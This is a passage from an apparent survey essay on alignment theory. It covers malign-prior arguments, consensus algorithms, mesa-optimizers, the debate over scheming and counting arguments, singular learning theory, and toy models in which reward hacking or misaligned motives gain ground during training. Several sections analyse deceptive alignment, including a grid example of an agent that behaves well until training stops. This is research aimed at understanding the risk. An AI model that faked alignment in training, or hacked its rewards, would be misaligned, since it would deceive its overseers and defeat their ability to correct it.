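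Michael Cohen objects in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that the inhabitants can't observe which part of their universe the program reads out. If the program had 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, there would be 3^80 combinations and no evidence about which was right. Christiano replies that the inhabitants could ignore the combinations they can't influence and target many of the others at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or creating events of unusually high energy. A short program might find these more easily than it could find a camera on Earth.

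Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that simulating the inhabitants is unnecessary. If the inhabitants choose at random among important worlds, a program that makes the same choice directly should be shorter than one that simulates a universe whose inhabitants make it. Cohen and Hutter add that the inhabitants must also specify the camera's location, so simulating them gives no advantage there. Christiano doubts that the direct program would be shorter, because it would have to spell out what makes a world important, which the inhabitants can work out for themselves.

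*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses another objection, that manipulating the prior would have to take much less computing power than using it. The reply there is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic partly accepts Christiano's argument. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer, so its hypotheses include ones in which its data come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. A simulating civilisation would care only about places with decision-makers, which makes the camera that supplies the data easier to locate. But this civilisation's universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly quickly and have enough computing power for huge numbers of simulations, and its inhabitants would have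 to care about other universes. The former sceptic guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

In 2020 Christiano described the underlying problem as a poor prior. Agents inside a hypothesis can reason about which worlds are plausible and so reach a better prior than the learner's. Christiano therefore prefers to improve the learner's prior until no such agent can predict better than the learner.

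### Acting only when the hypotheses agree

Cohen proposed a different defence in 2021, which Demski calls the consensus algorithm. It leaves the malign hypotheses in place but limits their influence. The algorithm keeps a list of the leading hypotheses, perhaps the 100 most probable, and makes a prediction only when they agree. Otherwise it asks a person for the answer and drops the hypotheses that were wrong. If at least one hypothesis on the list is harmless and always right, the malign ones can force the system to ask for help but can't make it give a false answer.

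Cohen argues that the assumption of a correct hypothesis is realistic for systems that imitate people, because the system can be bigger than the person it imitates. The system would also ask for help less and less often. Demski has several objections:

- **Cost.** Running 100 hypotheses takes 100 times as much computing power. For neural networks, the list might come from repeating the training with different starting weights. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe model, ten runs would include at least one with a probability of 65%, and thirty runs with a probability of 96%. But the runs probably succeed or fail together, in which case repeating them adds little.
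- **No perfect hypothesis.** Even if a person's behaviour depended on only 100 neurons with ten settings each, an exact match would require a list of 10^100 hypotheses. Without one, the best harmless hypothesis will sometimes be wrong when a malign one is right by luck, and the system may drop it.
- **Slow learning.** The best available limit on how long the system takes to settle on the right hypothesis grows faster than any computable function of the hypotheses' length. Developers therefore can't keep the system in a safe setting until it no longer needs help.
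- **Control over questions.** A malign hypothesis can still choose when to disagree. It could make a self-driving car ask for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or time its questions to influence the people who answer them.

Demski considers the last objection the most serious. It applies wherever a pause or a question can do harm, so it depends on the environment as well as the prior. Kosoy's agent also hands over control when a single hypothesis counts against an action, but the proof assumes that handing over is always safe.

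### What applies to trained networks

Kosoy's example of the two swapped worlds applies to any learner, including a neural network, because it assumes nothing about how the agent learns. Many networks learn from fixed datasets or in simulators that can be reset after a mistake, so traps matter mainly once a system acts in the real world. The theorem that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything doesn't apply directly to a finite network, which can't represent every computable environment and usually stops learning at some point. But a reinforcement learner that keeps taking occasional random actions will eventually enter any trap that stays within reach.

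The dogmatic prior requires an agent that plans ahead and gives great weight to hell. Leike and Hutter don't show that ordinary training produces such an agent, but other learners can avoid evidence in the same way. A reinforcement learner that stops trying an action gets no more data about it, and may never discover that the action has become worthwhile.

The malign prior's implications for networks are less clear. No real network can run through all programs or simulate whole universes, and the argument may not apply to the approximations people can build. A network might still contain a much simpler agent with its own goals, but that needs a separate argument based on how networks are trained.

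Most of the positive guarantees also require the true hypothesis to be among those the agent considers, a condition called realizability. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* argues that this condition can't be met in the real world, because the agent would have to model a world that includes the computer it runs on. Kosoy comments there that regret bounds are still a useful target for non-Bayesian algorithms, but that little can be proved about deep reinforcement learning "because we understand deep learning so poorly".

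The consensus algorithm is easy to imitate by training several copies of a network, but this helps only if the copies make different mistakes. The models that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different random seeds disagreed on stress tests, so a system built from them would sometimes have asked for help. CoinRun agents trained from different seeds all ran to the right, so a consensus of them would have run past the coin without asking for help.

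## Arguments about whether training produces hidden goals

Ordinary training might also produce a network with goals of its own, without any simulated universes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could happen.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead for the best move is an optimizer, but a bottle cap is not, even if its designer searched through many designs. In machine learning, the training algorithm (the base optimizer) searches through possible network weights for ones that do well on the base objective, such as reward. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective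 is called the mesa-objective.

Programmers directly choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training scores only the network's behaviour, so the two objectives need to agree only on the training data. A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on that data but not in general. For example, a cleaning robot that aims to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible would clean well in training, but given the chance it might scatter the dust again to keep sweeping. Another robot might aim to reduce the amount of stuff in existence, and clean well only because it wrongly believes that sweeping destroys dirt. Its behaviour could change once it learned otherwise, even if the floors stayed the same.

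Behaviour alone does not show whether a network is a mesa-optimizer. The CoinRun agent might search for routes to the right, or it might just have learned to jump when an obstacle is near. Someone would have to look inside the network to find out, and Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that there was no precise general definition of an optimizer to check it against.

### Features of the task and of the base optimizer

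Hubinger and colleagues sort the conditions for mesa-optimizers into features of the task (the training data and base objective) and features of the base optimizer (the training algorithm and architecture). This is close to the division between world-side and learner-side causes. They discuss four features of the task:

- Diverse tasks favour search, because a network that searches can work out what to do in a situation it has never met.
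- Tasks that need complicated behaviour favour it too. The turns through one long maze can take more space to write down than a general method for solving mazes.
- Narrow tasks make it less likely. A few simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, so developers might avoid mesa-optimizers by training many specialised systems instead of one general one.
- Tasks that involve people may make it more likely, since people plan, and a network that can predict planning may be able to reuse the same machinery to plan.

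A toy model illustrates the effect of diversity. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. It spends f(x) bits on building a network that can do x bits of search for itself, and divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

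(P − f(x)) / N + x

The x isn't divided by N, the number of situations, because the network can use all its search on whatever situation it is in. With the invented values P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best choice for two situations is x = 1, and the base optimizer supplies nearly all the optimization. For 40 situations, the best choice is x = 20, and the base optimizer supplies only 15 bits for each situation.

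The features of the base optimizer are:

- Reachability. Training usually proceeds by small changes that each improve the score. Half a search algorithm may be useless, in which case training may never build the rest.
- Capacity. A larger or more flexible network can represent more algorithms, including ones that search.
- Preferences among solutions. A bias towards short descriptions favours search, while a penalty on running time favours ready-made rules.
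- Memory. A network that can store intermediate results can search for longer.
- Built-in search. If programmers supply a search procedure, as they do in some game-playing systems, the network gains less by developing its own.

The two lists overlap somewhat. For instance, a task that requires complicated behaviour makes search more likely only if the learner's inductive bias favours short descriptions. To separate the effects of the task and the bias, researchers could train one architecture on narrow and diverse versions of a task, then train a different architecture on the same versions. They would still need a way to recognise search inside a network.

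Other conditions affect whether a mesa-optimizer has the wrong objective. In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the light. Agents that pursue button presses behave identically to agents that pursue light, so they score the same. The timing of the reward distinguishes the two objectives, because the reward arrives with the light. But training can't use that timing to choose between the agents, because their scores depend only on their behaviour.

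Complex tasks also favour easy substitutes for the real objective. If humans cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that this slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain. For the same reason, a penalty on running time could make mesa-optimizers rarer but make any that appear more likely to have the wrong objective.

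Hubinger and colleagues suggest adversarial training, in which developers look for situations where a wrong objective leads to bad behaviour and add them to the training data. They list it under the base optimizer, but it is a world-side fix because it changes the data. They warn that it may produce a network that has an accurate model of what the trainers want but still has a different objective.

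### Deceptive alignment

A mesa-optimizer is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because doing so helps it achieve a different objective later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training stops after the second episode. If the agent goes to B in either of the first two episodes, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. An agent that knows all this does best by going to A twice and then to B three times.

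They give three conditions for this behaviour:

1. The mesa-optimizer's objective extends beyond the next change to its weights.
2. It knows that training is selecting for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, because training will stop or because it can escape.

Each condition depends partly on the task. Training on problems that need planning across episodes encourages long-term objectives, text about machine learning can reveal how training works, and developers usually stop training at some point. Whether a network develops such an objective or makes these inferences also depends on the learner. Researchers can look for each condition separately in real models.

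In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it does well in training as part of a plan to later gain power for itself or other AI systems. A model that only wants high reward on its current task is not a schemer, although it may also mislead its trainers to get that reward.

A perfect schemer behaves in training just as an aligned model does. The likelihood ratio in the odds formula is then 1, so more training of the same kind doesn't change the prior odds. The debate about deceptive alignment is therefore mostly about inductive bias. Training data can still help before a model understands its situation, because a bad goal is then more likely to reduce its reward. It can also help if the model mistakes a trap for a real chance to act on its goal.

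### Counting the possible goals

Carlsmith sets out what is known as the counting argument in four steps. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins:

1. To do well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins, something closely tied to them in training, or the reward itself.
2. Almost any long-term goal can lead a schemer to do well, whether it is about paperclips, staples or happiness, provided scheming is a good way to achieve it.
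3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well.
4. Other things being equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer.

Steps 1 and 2 depend largely on the task: what it rewards, and whether good behaviour in training would lead to power later. The move from step 3 to step 4 assumes that the learner is about equally likely to pick any of the models counted.

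Carlsmith doubts that assumption. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he will eat. Even a huge majority of schemers might not matter much. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of training could at least halve the number still in contention. A hundred steps would then overcome that majority, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps help only if something in training, such as a slightly better score, favours the non-schemer.

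Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. *Summing up "Scheming AIs"* asks why anyone would expect a non-schemer if so many goals lead to nearly perfect performance. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) likewise includes the condition "absent any strong reason" in its general statement of such arguments. This condition allows for evidence about the learner but doesn't specify how much weight scheming deserves without such evidence.

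Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They cite an experiment in which a network was trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so almost every function that fits the 992 examples gives the wrong sum for nearly all the other pairs. The network still did well on new pairs.

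Networks could reach the bad solutions, but ordinary training had avoided them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the test set, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well.

Belrose and Pope object that the counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability if there is no reason to favour one. The results depend on how the possibilities are divided up. "Scheming" and "not scheming" would get 50% each, while a list of individual goals might give scheming nearly 100%. A counting argument therefore needs a justified rule (a measure) for how much weight each solution gets. They think the hazy version of the argument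 has the same fault and is also too vague to assess.

One reply to counting arguments is that they should count settings of the weights rather than functions, because training adjusts weights and many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network has 20 adjustable bits. A simple function that depends on 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2^15 settings produce it. A function that depends on 15 leaves 5 free, so only 2^5 settings produce it. The simple function therefore has 1,024 times as many settings, and a count of settings can predict good generalisation even though most functions generalise badly.

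Some evidence suggests that this is a reasonable measure. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often training finds a given solution with how often random weights that fit the data produce it, and found the two fairly similar. But nobody can yet classify the settings of a large network by goal and count them, so the result doesn't show which goals rank higher on this measure.

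In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. A specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness", and if random bits fill the blank, almost any resulting goal is compatible with scheming. A reviewer who had given the essay a grudging +9 lowered the score to +1 because of Byrnes's comment. The reviewer still had a reason to doubt broad counting arguments, because moving the coin in only a couple of percent of CoinRun's training levels fixed the failure, although astronomically many strange rules would also have fit those levels.

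CoinRun is good evidence against the claim that if many rules fit the data, training will rarely produce the intended behaviour. It provides little evidence about scheming, because a CoinRun agent can't reason about its own training. Byrnes accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger from systems that can't scheme.

Success at addition is also weaker evidence about goals than it appears. A capable system can notice and correct a wrong sum when a later step fails, but it gets no similar sign that its goal differs from the one its trainers intended. The most direct test would be to train many models capable of scheming and count how many do, but this requires a way to recognise schemers that behave well.

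Belrose and Pope also question whether networks have goals that can be counted. They see a goal as a way of describing behaviour, not as a separate component that training fills in. Their example is a hospital system that generates surgery plans with a language model and chooses the plan with the lowest predicted risk of a malpractice lawsuit. If it searched harder, they argue, it would choose odd plans, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever, rather than plans to blackmail the managers into cancelling surgery. Hubinger and colleagues admit that they assume, but have not shown, that internal search leads to coherent objectives.

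### Simpler goals

The simplicity argument gives schemers an advantage even if each model counts only in proportion to its simplicity. Hubinger's 2022 talk compares three kinds of model that all fully understand what their trainers want. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the trainers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and does what the trainers want for now. Hubinger's argument has three premises:

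1. The task is hard enough that all three models need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in their goals.
2. A complicated intended goal takes many bits to specify, either directly or as a pointer to the right part of the model's knowledge. A deceptive model can have whichever long-term goal is simplest.
3. Training favours models with short descriptions.

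The first two premises are about the task, although the first also assumes that knowledge, planning and goals are separate parts of the model. The third is about the learner. If the intended goal is simple, such as predicting the next word, the deceptive model has little or no advantage. Hubinger therefore expected language models to be less likely to become deceptive in pretraining than in later training on human feedback.

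Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals but estimates that this saves a tiny share of a model's parameters. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer still has to represent honesty in order to fake it, so it saves parameters only on the pointer that makes the concept a goal. Fifty bits would be enough to pick out any one of 2^50 concepts. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the model.

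Even a small difference in simplicity might matter if two models were otherwise exactly tied and training strongly favoured the simpler one. But the argument would then imply very strange schemers. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect coins should end up pursuing hydrogen, which Carlsmith finds implausible. Goals related to training may be easier to represent, but that would also apply to the intended goal.

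There is also disagreement about what "simple" means. Belrose and Pope point out that if it just means "likely", the third premise is true by definition and provides no evidence about schemers. The premise makes a prediction only if researchers measure simplicity independently of what training tends to produce, for example by counting the parameters a goal uses. They could then make the intended goal more complicated and see whether deceptive models became more common, as the argument predicts.

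### The cost of extra reasoning

A deceptive model probably has to think more than one that isn't deceptive. It has to conclude that it should do well in training, and keep checking whether it is safe to stop. Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to do well took ten of those steps, it would use 0.1% of the total. Watching for a safe opportunity to escape would take more computation, especially if the trainers set traps.

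Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of this extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. The comparison is very rough, because one figure is a share of parameters and the other a share of computing steps, and the two may affect the score differently. Hubinger and colleagues note that the extra reasoning might also be a small part of the total computation on a difficult task.

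How much time a model loses by scheming depends on the task, including how much spare time it allows and how closely people watch the model. Whether the lost time matters depends on the learner. A training process that favours fast models will penalise a schemer even if its answers are right, while one that scores only answers will penalise it only if the lost time causes mistakes. Developers could test this by giving models more or less time to think, though they would again need to recognise the schemers.

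Hubinger doubts that developers will want a strong bias towards speed. As a network grows, its error on new data can rise until the network is just large enough to fit the training data, then fall again at larger sizes. In one translation experiment, choosing the smallest network that fit the training data would have given the worst results on new text. Rewarding models for using less computation on easy questions might hurt performance less, but a model could still be deceptive on the hard ones.

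Belrose and Pope suggest two other biases that count against scheming. Deep networks behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. Networks are also biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly at a subtle sign that it can safely misbehave. The first point is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before answering, since they can use the network many times in a row. Carlsmith replied that evidence that training disfavours schemers would be worth presenting directly, because it could matter even if the counting argument gave some initial reason to worry.

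### Why short or fast programs might not be safe

Developers could try to use these biases to exclude mesa-optimizers altogether. If every mesa-optimizer were longer or slower than some harmless model that did equally well, they could choose the shortest or fastest model. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* explains why nobody knows how to guarantee this.

A mesa-optimizer seems to need a goal and a way to plan in addition to everything an ordinary predictor needs, so it should be a longer program, but the difference may be small. Demski points out that when the data include people, even an ordinary predictor has to describe goals and planning, and when the data also cover machine learning, it has to describe training. A mesa-optimizer could reuse these descriptions, so a short piece of extra code might be enough to turn a harmless program into a treacherous one. Because this difficulty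 comes from the task, Demski suggests looking for tasks that don't require knowledge of agents.

Limiting computation has different problems. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively conjectured in 2019 that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, so a small one does little computation. Hubinger and Kosoy have since proposed counterexamples, although whether the conjecture holds may depend on how its terms are defined. A circuit that runs a clever algorithm can be far smaller than a table of stored answers, since a table for 100 yes-or-no inputs needs 2^100 entries.

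Another option is to penalise both length and time. Levin complexity adds the length of a program in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Doubling the running time therefore adds one bit to the penalty, and multiplying it by a million adds only about 20. Developers could penalise time more heavily, but Demski sees two difficulties. First, the human brain uses roughly the same maximum effort for each output, so a limit that excludes only computations whose time grows faster than that would still allow humanlike intelligence. Second, a program that has to run for years, such as an AI system that controls traffic, could spread a dangerous calculation over the whole period.

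These objections show that a bias towards short or fast programs may not be enough to prevent mesa-optimizers, but they don't show that such programs usually are mesa-optimizers.

### The order in which a model learns

The counting, simplicity and speed arguments compare finished models, but the path training takes may matter too. Hubinger's talk distinguishes two possibilities. With low path dependence, similar training runs arrive at essentially the same solution, and general biases such as simplicity determine which one. With high path dependence, small differences early in training can lead to very different models.

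Hubinger thought in 2022 that high and low path dependence were both plausible, and leaned slightly towards low. Copies of the language model BERT that researchers fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised very differently, which supports high path dependence. In support of low path dependence, networks trained on arithmetic sometimes memorise their examples for a long time and then settle on the exact method, a change known as grokking. The degree of path dependence may vary with the task and the learner, as the effect of random seeds does.

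Under high path dependence, Hubinger expects training to go as follows:

1. The model learns rough goals, such as "go right", along with facts about the world.
2. Improving either one brings diminishing returns, so training improves both together. The model learns how its own training works before its goals are exactly right.
3. It now knows more about what its trainers want than its goals reflect, and any change that puts this knowledge to use improves its score.
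4. Training could point the model's goal at what the trainers want, but the pointer has to be exact. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, which fails if a person hatches the egg.
5. Training could instead turn the rough goals into long-term ones. The model then does what the trainers want in order to pursue those goals later. Hubinger thinks this change is smaller and improves the score sooner.

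The second step depends on the task. If the intended goal is simple, the model may learn it before it learns about training, and deception then brings no improvement. The fifth step is mainly a claim about the learner, since judging it requires knowing which changes to the weights are small and which improve the score. Researchers could save copies of a model throughout training and check whether it understood the intended goal before it understood its own training. They could then continue training each copy on different data.

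Others doubt that the whole sequence is likely. David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that deceptive alignment requires four separate properties, beginning with goal-directed behaviour. Carlsmith adds that a model might keep changing even after it starts to scheme. If so, good behaviour in training would not protect its goal, and the model would have less reason to scheme.

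### How strong the bias would have to be

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, while Belrose and Pope put it at 0.1% or less. The two estimates cover somewhat different cases. Carlsmith assumes a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has trained on long real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope are estimating the chance that scheming appears spontaneously in future AI systems. Someone who thought Carlsmith's assumptions had a 2% chance of holding could accept his 25% figure and still put the overall probability of scheming from such models at 0.5%.

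Hubinger would rather know how many bits separate deceptive models from the others. If training favoured deceptive models by 10 bits, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1, and a modest change to the learner might reverse them. Training a few thousand models would also probably produce at least one that was not deceptive, but someone would have to be able to identify it. If the difference were 10,000 bits, repeated training would be hopeless, and developers might need a fundamentally different way to train models.

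## Mathematical models of how starting tendencies and rewards combine

A measure, in bits, of how strongly a learner favours a bad solution is useful only alongside an estimate of how quickly training can overcome that preference. Several mathematical models combine the two. One describes a learner that applies Bayes' rule to a fixed set of examples, and the others describe reinforcement learning, where a system's own behaviour determines what it learns from.

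### When a simple solution beats a more accurate one

In the CoinRun calculation, ordinary levels fitted both hypotheses equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) considers a case in which the data favour the intended solution, but the learner may still prefer another. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour.

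Suppose a network could settle on solution u, which is simple but not what its developers want, or on solution v, which is complex and is what they want. Each stands for a whole region of similar weights. After n training examples, a Bayesian learner's preference is approximately

log odds of u over v = −n(ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n

A positive result favours u, and the logarithms are natural. The loss ℓ(u) is solution u's average error per example, so ℓ(u) − ℓ(v) is how much worse u fits the data than v. The local learning coefficient λ(u) measures how complex u is, so λ(v) − λ(u) is how much more complex v is than u.

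The coefficient λ describes how precisely the weights have to be set. Halving the tolerated extra loss shrinks the volume of acceptable weights around a solution by a factor of about 2^λ. With n examples, the tolerated extra loss is in effect about 1/n, so the remaining volume is roughly n^−λ and its logarithm is −λ log n. Subtracting one solution's logarithm from the other's gives the second term of the formula. This calculation is a continuous version of the earlier count of weight settings.

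With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 20, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Accuracy term | Simplicity term | Log odds of u over v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −20 | +152 | +132 |
| 10,000 | −100 | +184 | +84 |
| 19,800 | −198 | +198 | about 0 |
| 30,000 | −300 | +206 | −94 |

The learner favours the bad solution until it has seen about 19,800 examples, and for the first 2,000, extra data strengthen that preference. The accuracy term eventually outweighs the simplicity term because it grows in proportion to n, while the simplicity term grows only with log n. The preference reverses abruptly, from odds of about 40,000 to 1 in favour of the bad solution at 18,600 examples to more than 50,000 to 1 against it at 21,000.

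Developers could make the change happen earlier, at about 9,100 examples, by either doubling the loss gap or halving the complexity gap. They might widen the loss gap by adding more examples on which u fails, or narrow the complexity gap with an architecture that represents v more easily. However, λ, and therefore the second term, depends on the data distribution as well as the learner.

If the loss gap is zero, as on ordinary CoinRun levels, the change never happens. In the earlier calculation, a million such levels left the odds at 8:1 because each hypothesis was a single fixed rule. Here each solution is a region of weights, and more data rule out more of the region that needs precise settings. If "go right" had a coefficient 1 lower than "get the coin", a thousand times as many ordinary levels would multiply the odds in favour of "go right" by a thousand.

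Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to human values, which have many exceptions and edge cases. A rule that ignores most of them could be much simpler and only slightly less accurate on the training data. Developers could then specify the right behaviour perfectly and still get a simplified version. This is mathematically possible, but nobody has measured the two gaps, in simplicity and in accuracy, for anything like a set of human values.

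### From Bayesian odds to ordinary training

The formula assumes independent examples and a large n, and it ignores smaller terms that may not cancel. It also describes a learner that considers all possible weights at once, whereas ordinary training adjusts one set of weights in small steps and may not end up where the Bayesian odds are highest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this and hypothesize that a network later in training resembles a Bayesian learner with more examples. But they have no way to convert between training steps and n, so the figure of 19,800 can't be turned into a length of training.

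Their main evidence comes from Carroll and colleagues (2025), who trained small networks, similar to language models, to continue a linear pattern from examples in the input. The networks first approached a general method, with a lower estimated λ, and later moved to a solution that memorised the training tasks, with a higher one. This order fits the theory, but the simpler solution was the one that generalised, so the experiment provides no example of simplicity causing a network to generalise badly.

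In a maze experiment in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent learned to find cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left at random. It then went reliably to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later headed straight for the cheese wherever it was. Its regret fell in steps while its estimated complexity rose in steps. An agent stopped in the middle phase would have looked much like the CoinRun agent, although its training data clearly favoured the correct goal.

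Both experiments show simple solutions coming before complex ones, which many theories of learning would predict. A more demanding test would vary the loss gap and the complexity gap separately and check whether the point at which the solution changes shifts as the formula predicts.

### Why the likelier of two equal behaviours gains ground

In reinforcement learning, a system can only learn from behaviour it tries. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published a toy model in July 2026 that shows how this can magnify a starting tendency.

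The model has a few possible behaviours. Behaviour i has an adjustable score θᵢ and a reward rᵢ, and its probability is

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / (sum of exp(θ) over all behaviours)

Let R be the average reward, the sum of each pᵢ × rᵢ. Training changes each score in whatever direction raises R fastest. Raising θᵢ makes behaviour i more likely and takes probability from all the behaviours in proportion, so its effect on R depends on how likely i already is and on how much better than average it is:

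change in θᵢ ∝ pᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

The difference rᵢ − R is called the advantage. Now take two behaviours, A and B, with the same reward r. The logarithm of pA/pB is just θA − θB, so

change in log(pA/pB) ∝ (pA − pB) × (r − R)

As long as the system sometimes does something worse, r is above the average R. If A starts out more likely than B, the right-hand side is positive and A's lead grows, even though both earn the same reward.

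Suppose A starts at 6% of attempts, B at 4%, and the other 90% fail. By the time only 1% of attempts fail, A is at about 91.5% and B at 7.5%, so the ratio of A to B has risen from 1.5 to about 12. If the system had started with A at 54%, B at 36%, and 10% failures, the ratio would have risen only to about 2.4. In this model, a starting tendency therefore grows most on tasks the system initially does badly.

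Real training estimates each update from a small group of attempts, so chance also affects the outcome. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with A and B equally likely often ended with one of them dominant, and which one varied between runs. Outcomes varied less with larger groups and smaller steps.

The effect depends on the assumption that every complete way of behaving has its own score. If a network instead had one setting for tone and a separate one for skill, and tone had no effect on reward, training would not change the tone setting, so the starting mixture of tones would stay the same. Real networks share parameters between behaviours in ways that nobody can fully describe. Geodesic lists other parameterisations, more behaviours and more tasks among the things still to study.

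### Honest work against hacking

Starting tendencies matter less if the rewards differ. In Geodesic's second case, a system can work honestly, reward hack or fail. It can solve only 80% of the tasks honestly, so honest work earns 0.8 on average. Reward hacking always works and earns 1.0, and failure earns nothing.

If honest work starts at 8% and hacking at 2%, the average reward is 0.084. The update for honest work is proportional to 0.08 × 0.716, or 0.057. The update for hacking is proportional to 0.02 × 0.916, or 0.018. Honest work gains about three times as fast, despite its lower reward, because the system tries it more often.

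This lead is temporary. Suppose training reaches a point where the system works honestly 98% of the time, hacks 2% of the time and never fails. The average reward is then 0.804, so honest work earns slightly less than average and starts to become less frequent. With exact updates, a system in this model always ends up with the highest-reward behaviour. Geodesic credits this result to Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who also found similar dynamics in language models built for the purpose.

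Starting with less hacking only delays it. Once failures have disappeared, hacking takes about nine times as long to reach half of all attempts from 0.2% as from 2%. That delay may be enough if developers stop training before then. With small groups of attempts, hacking may also go unsampled for a while, since a behaviour with a probability of 1% is absent from 92% of groups of eight. But a few early hacks sampled by chance can also promote hacking, and some of Geodesic's simulated runs learned to hack from starting points that were safe under exact updates.

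The length of training therefore affects whether a failure appears to come from the learner or from the rewards. In a short run, changing the starting tendencies could prevent hacking, so the experiment would point to a cause in the learner. In a long enough run, the same change would make no difference, and preventing hacking would require changing what the behaviours earn. A better checker could do this by bringing the reward for hacking below 0.8. Making the system more capable would also help, because if it could solve every task honestly, the two behaviours would earn the same and the more likely one would again become more common.

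This also complicates the use of random seeds as a diagnostic. D'Amour and colleagues took disagreement between identically trained models as a sign that the training data did not determine which behaviour the models learned. In the hacking case, runs stopped at the same point can disagree even though the reward clearly favours one behaviour, because of what they happened to sample early on.

### Motives that look the same in training

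Rewards usually depend on what a system does, whatever its reasons. The behavioural selection model, an informal account of how AI systems acquire motivations, extends the idea of selection from actions to what produces them. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes the model's definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the system's actions would have differed without it. The model's main prediction is that patterns correlated with high reward gain influence during training.

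Geodesic's third case models this mathematically. The system is a mixture of three patterns: one that usually fails, one that completes tasks for good reasons (aligned), and one that completes them for bad reasons (misaligned). Each pattern makes some actions more likely than others, so each has its own average reward. The aligned and misaligned patterns act identically in training, so they have the same average reward. The mathematics is then the same as for two equally rewarded behaviours, and the motive that is already more likely becomes more likely still.

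For example, suppose the aligned pattern completes 90% of tasks both in training and in new situations. The misaligned pattern completes 90% in training but only 10% in new situations, and the ineffective pattern completes 10% in both. If the system starts with 6% aligned and 4% misaligned, then by the time the ineffective pattern is down to 1%, the system completes 89% of training tasks and 83% of new ones. If we swap the two starting figures, the system's training performance is the same at every stage, but at that same point it completes only 16% of new tasks.

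More training of the same kind can't correct the second system, and examining its training scores more closely can't reveal the problem because the scores don't differ. Developers would have to change the starting mixture, which changes the learner for this stage of training, or change the data by adding training situations in which the two motives lead to different actions.

The result holds only if the two patterns are exactly tied, which may be unrealistic. A schemer has some chance of misbehaving in training, and Geodesic suggests that this would make the scheming pattern a slightly worse explanation of the good behaviour that earns reward. The honest pattern might then gain influence even if it started out much rarer. A small disadvantage from the extra reasoning that scheming requires would also favour the honest pattern. Conversely, a motive that led the model to notice a few more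 opportunities to score well would gain an advantage.

Geodesic describes the whole model as a source of intuitions, not as proof that large language models behave the same way. The model represents motives as a weighted mixture of separate policies, but a network might have no such separable parts.

### Tests on language models

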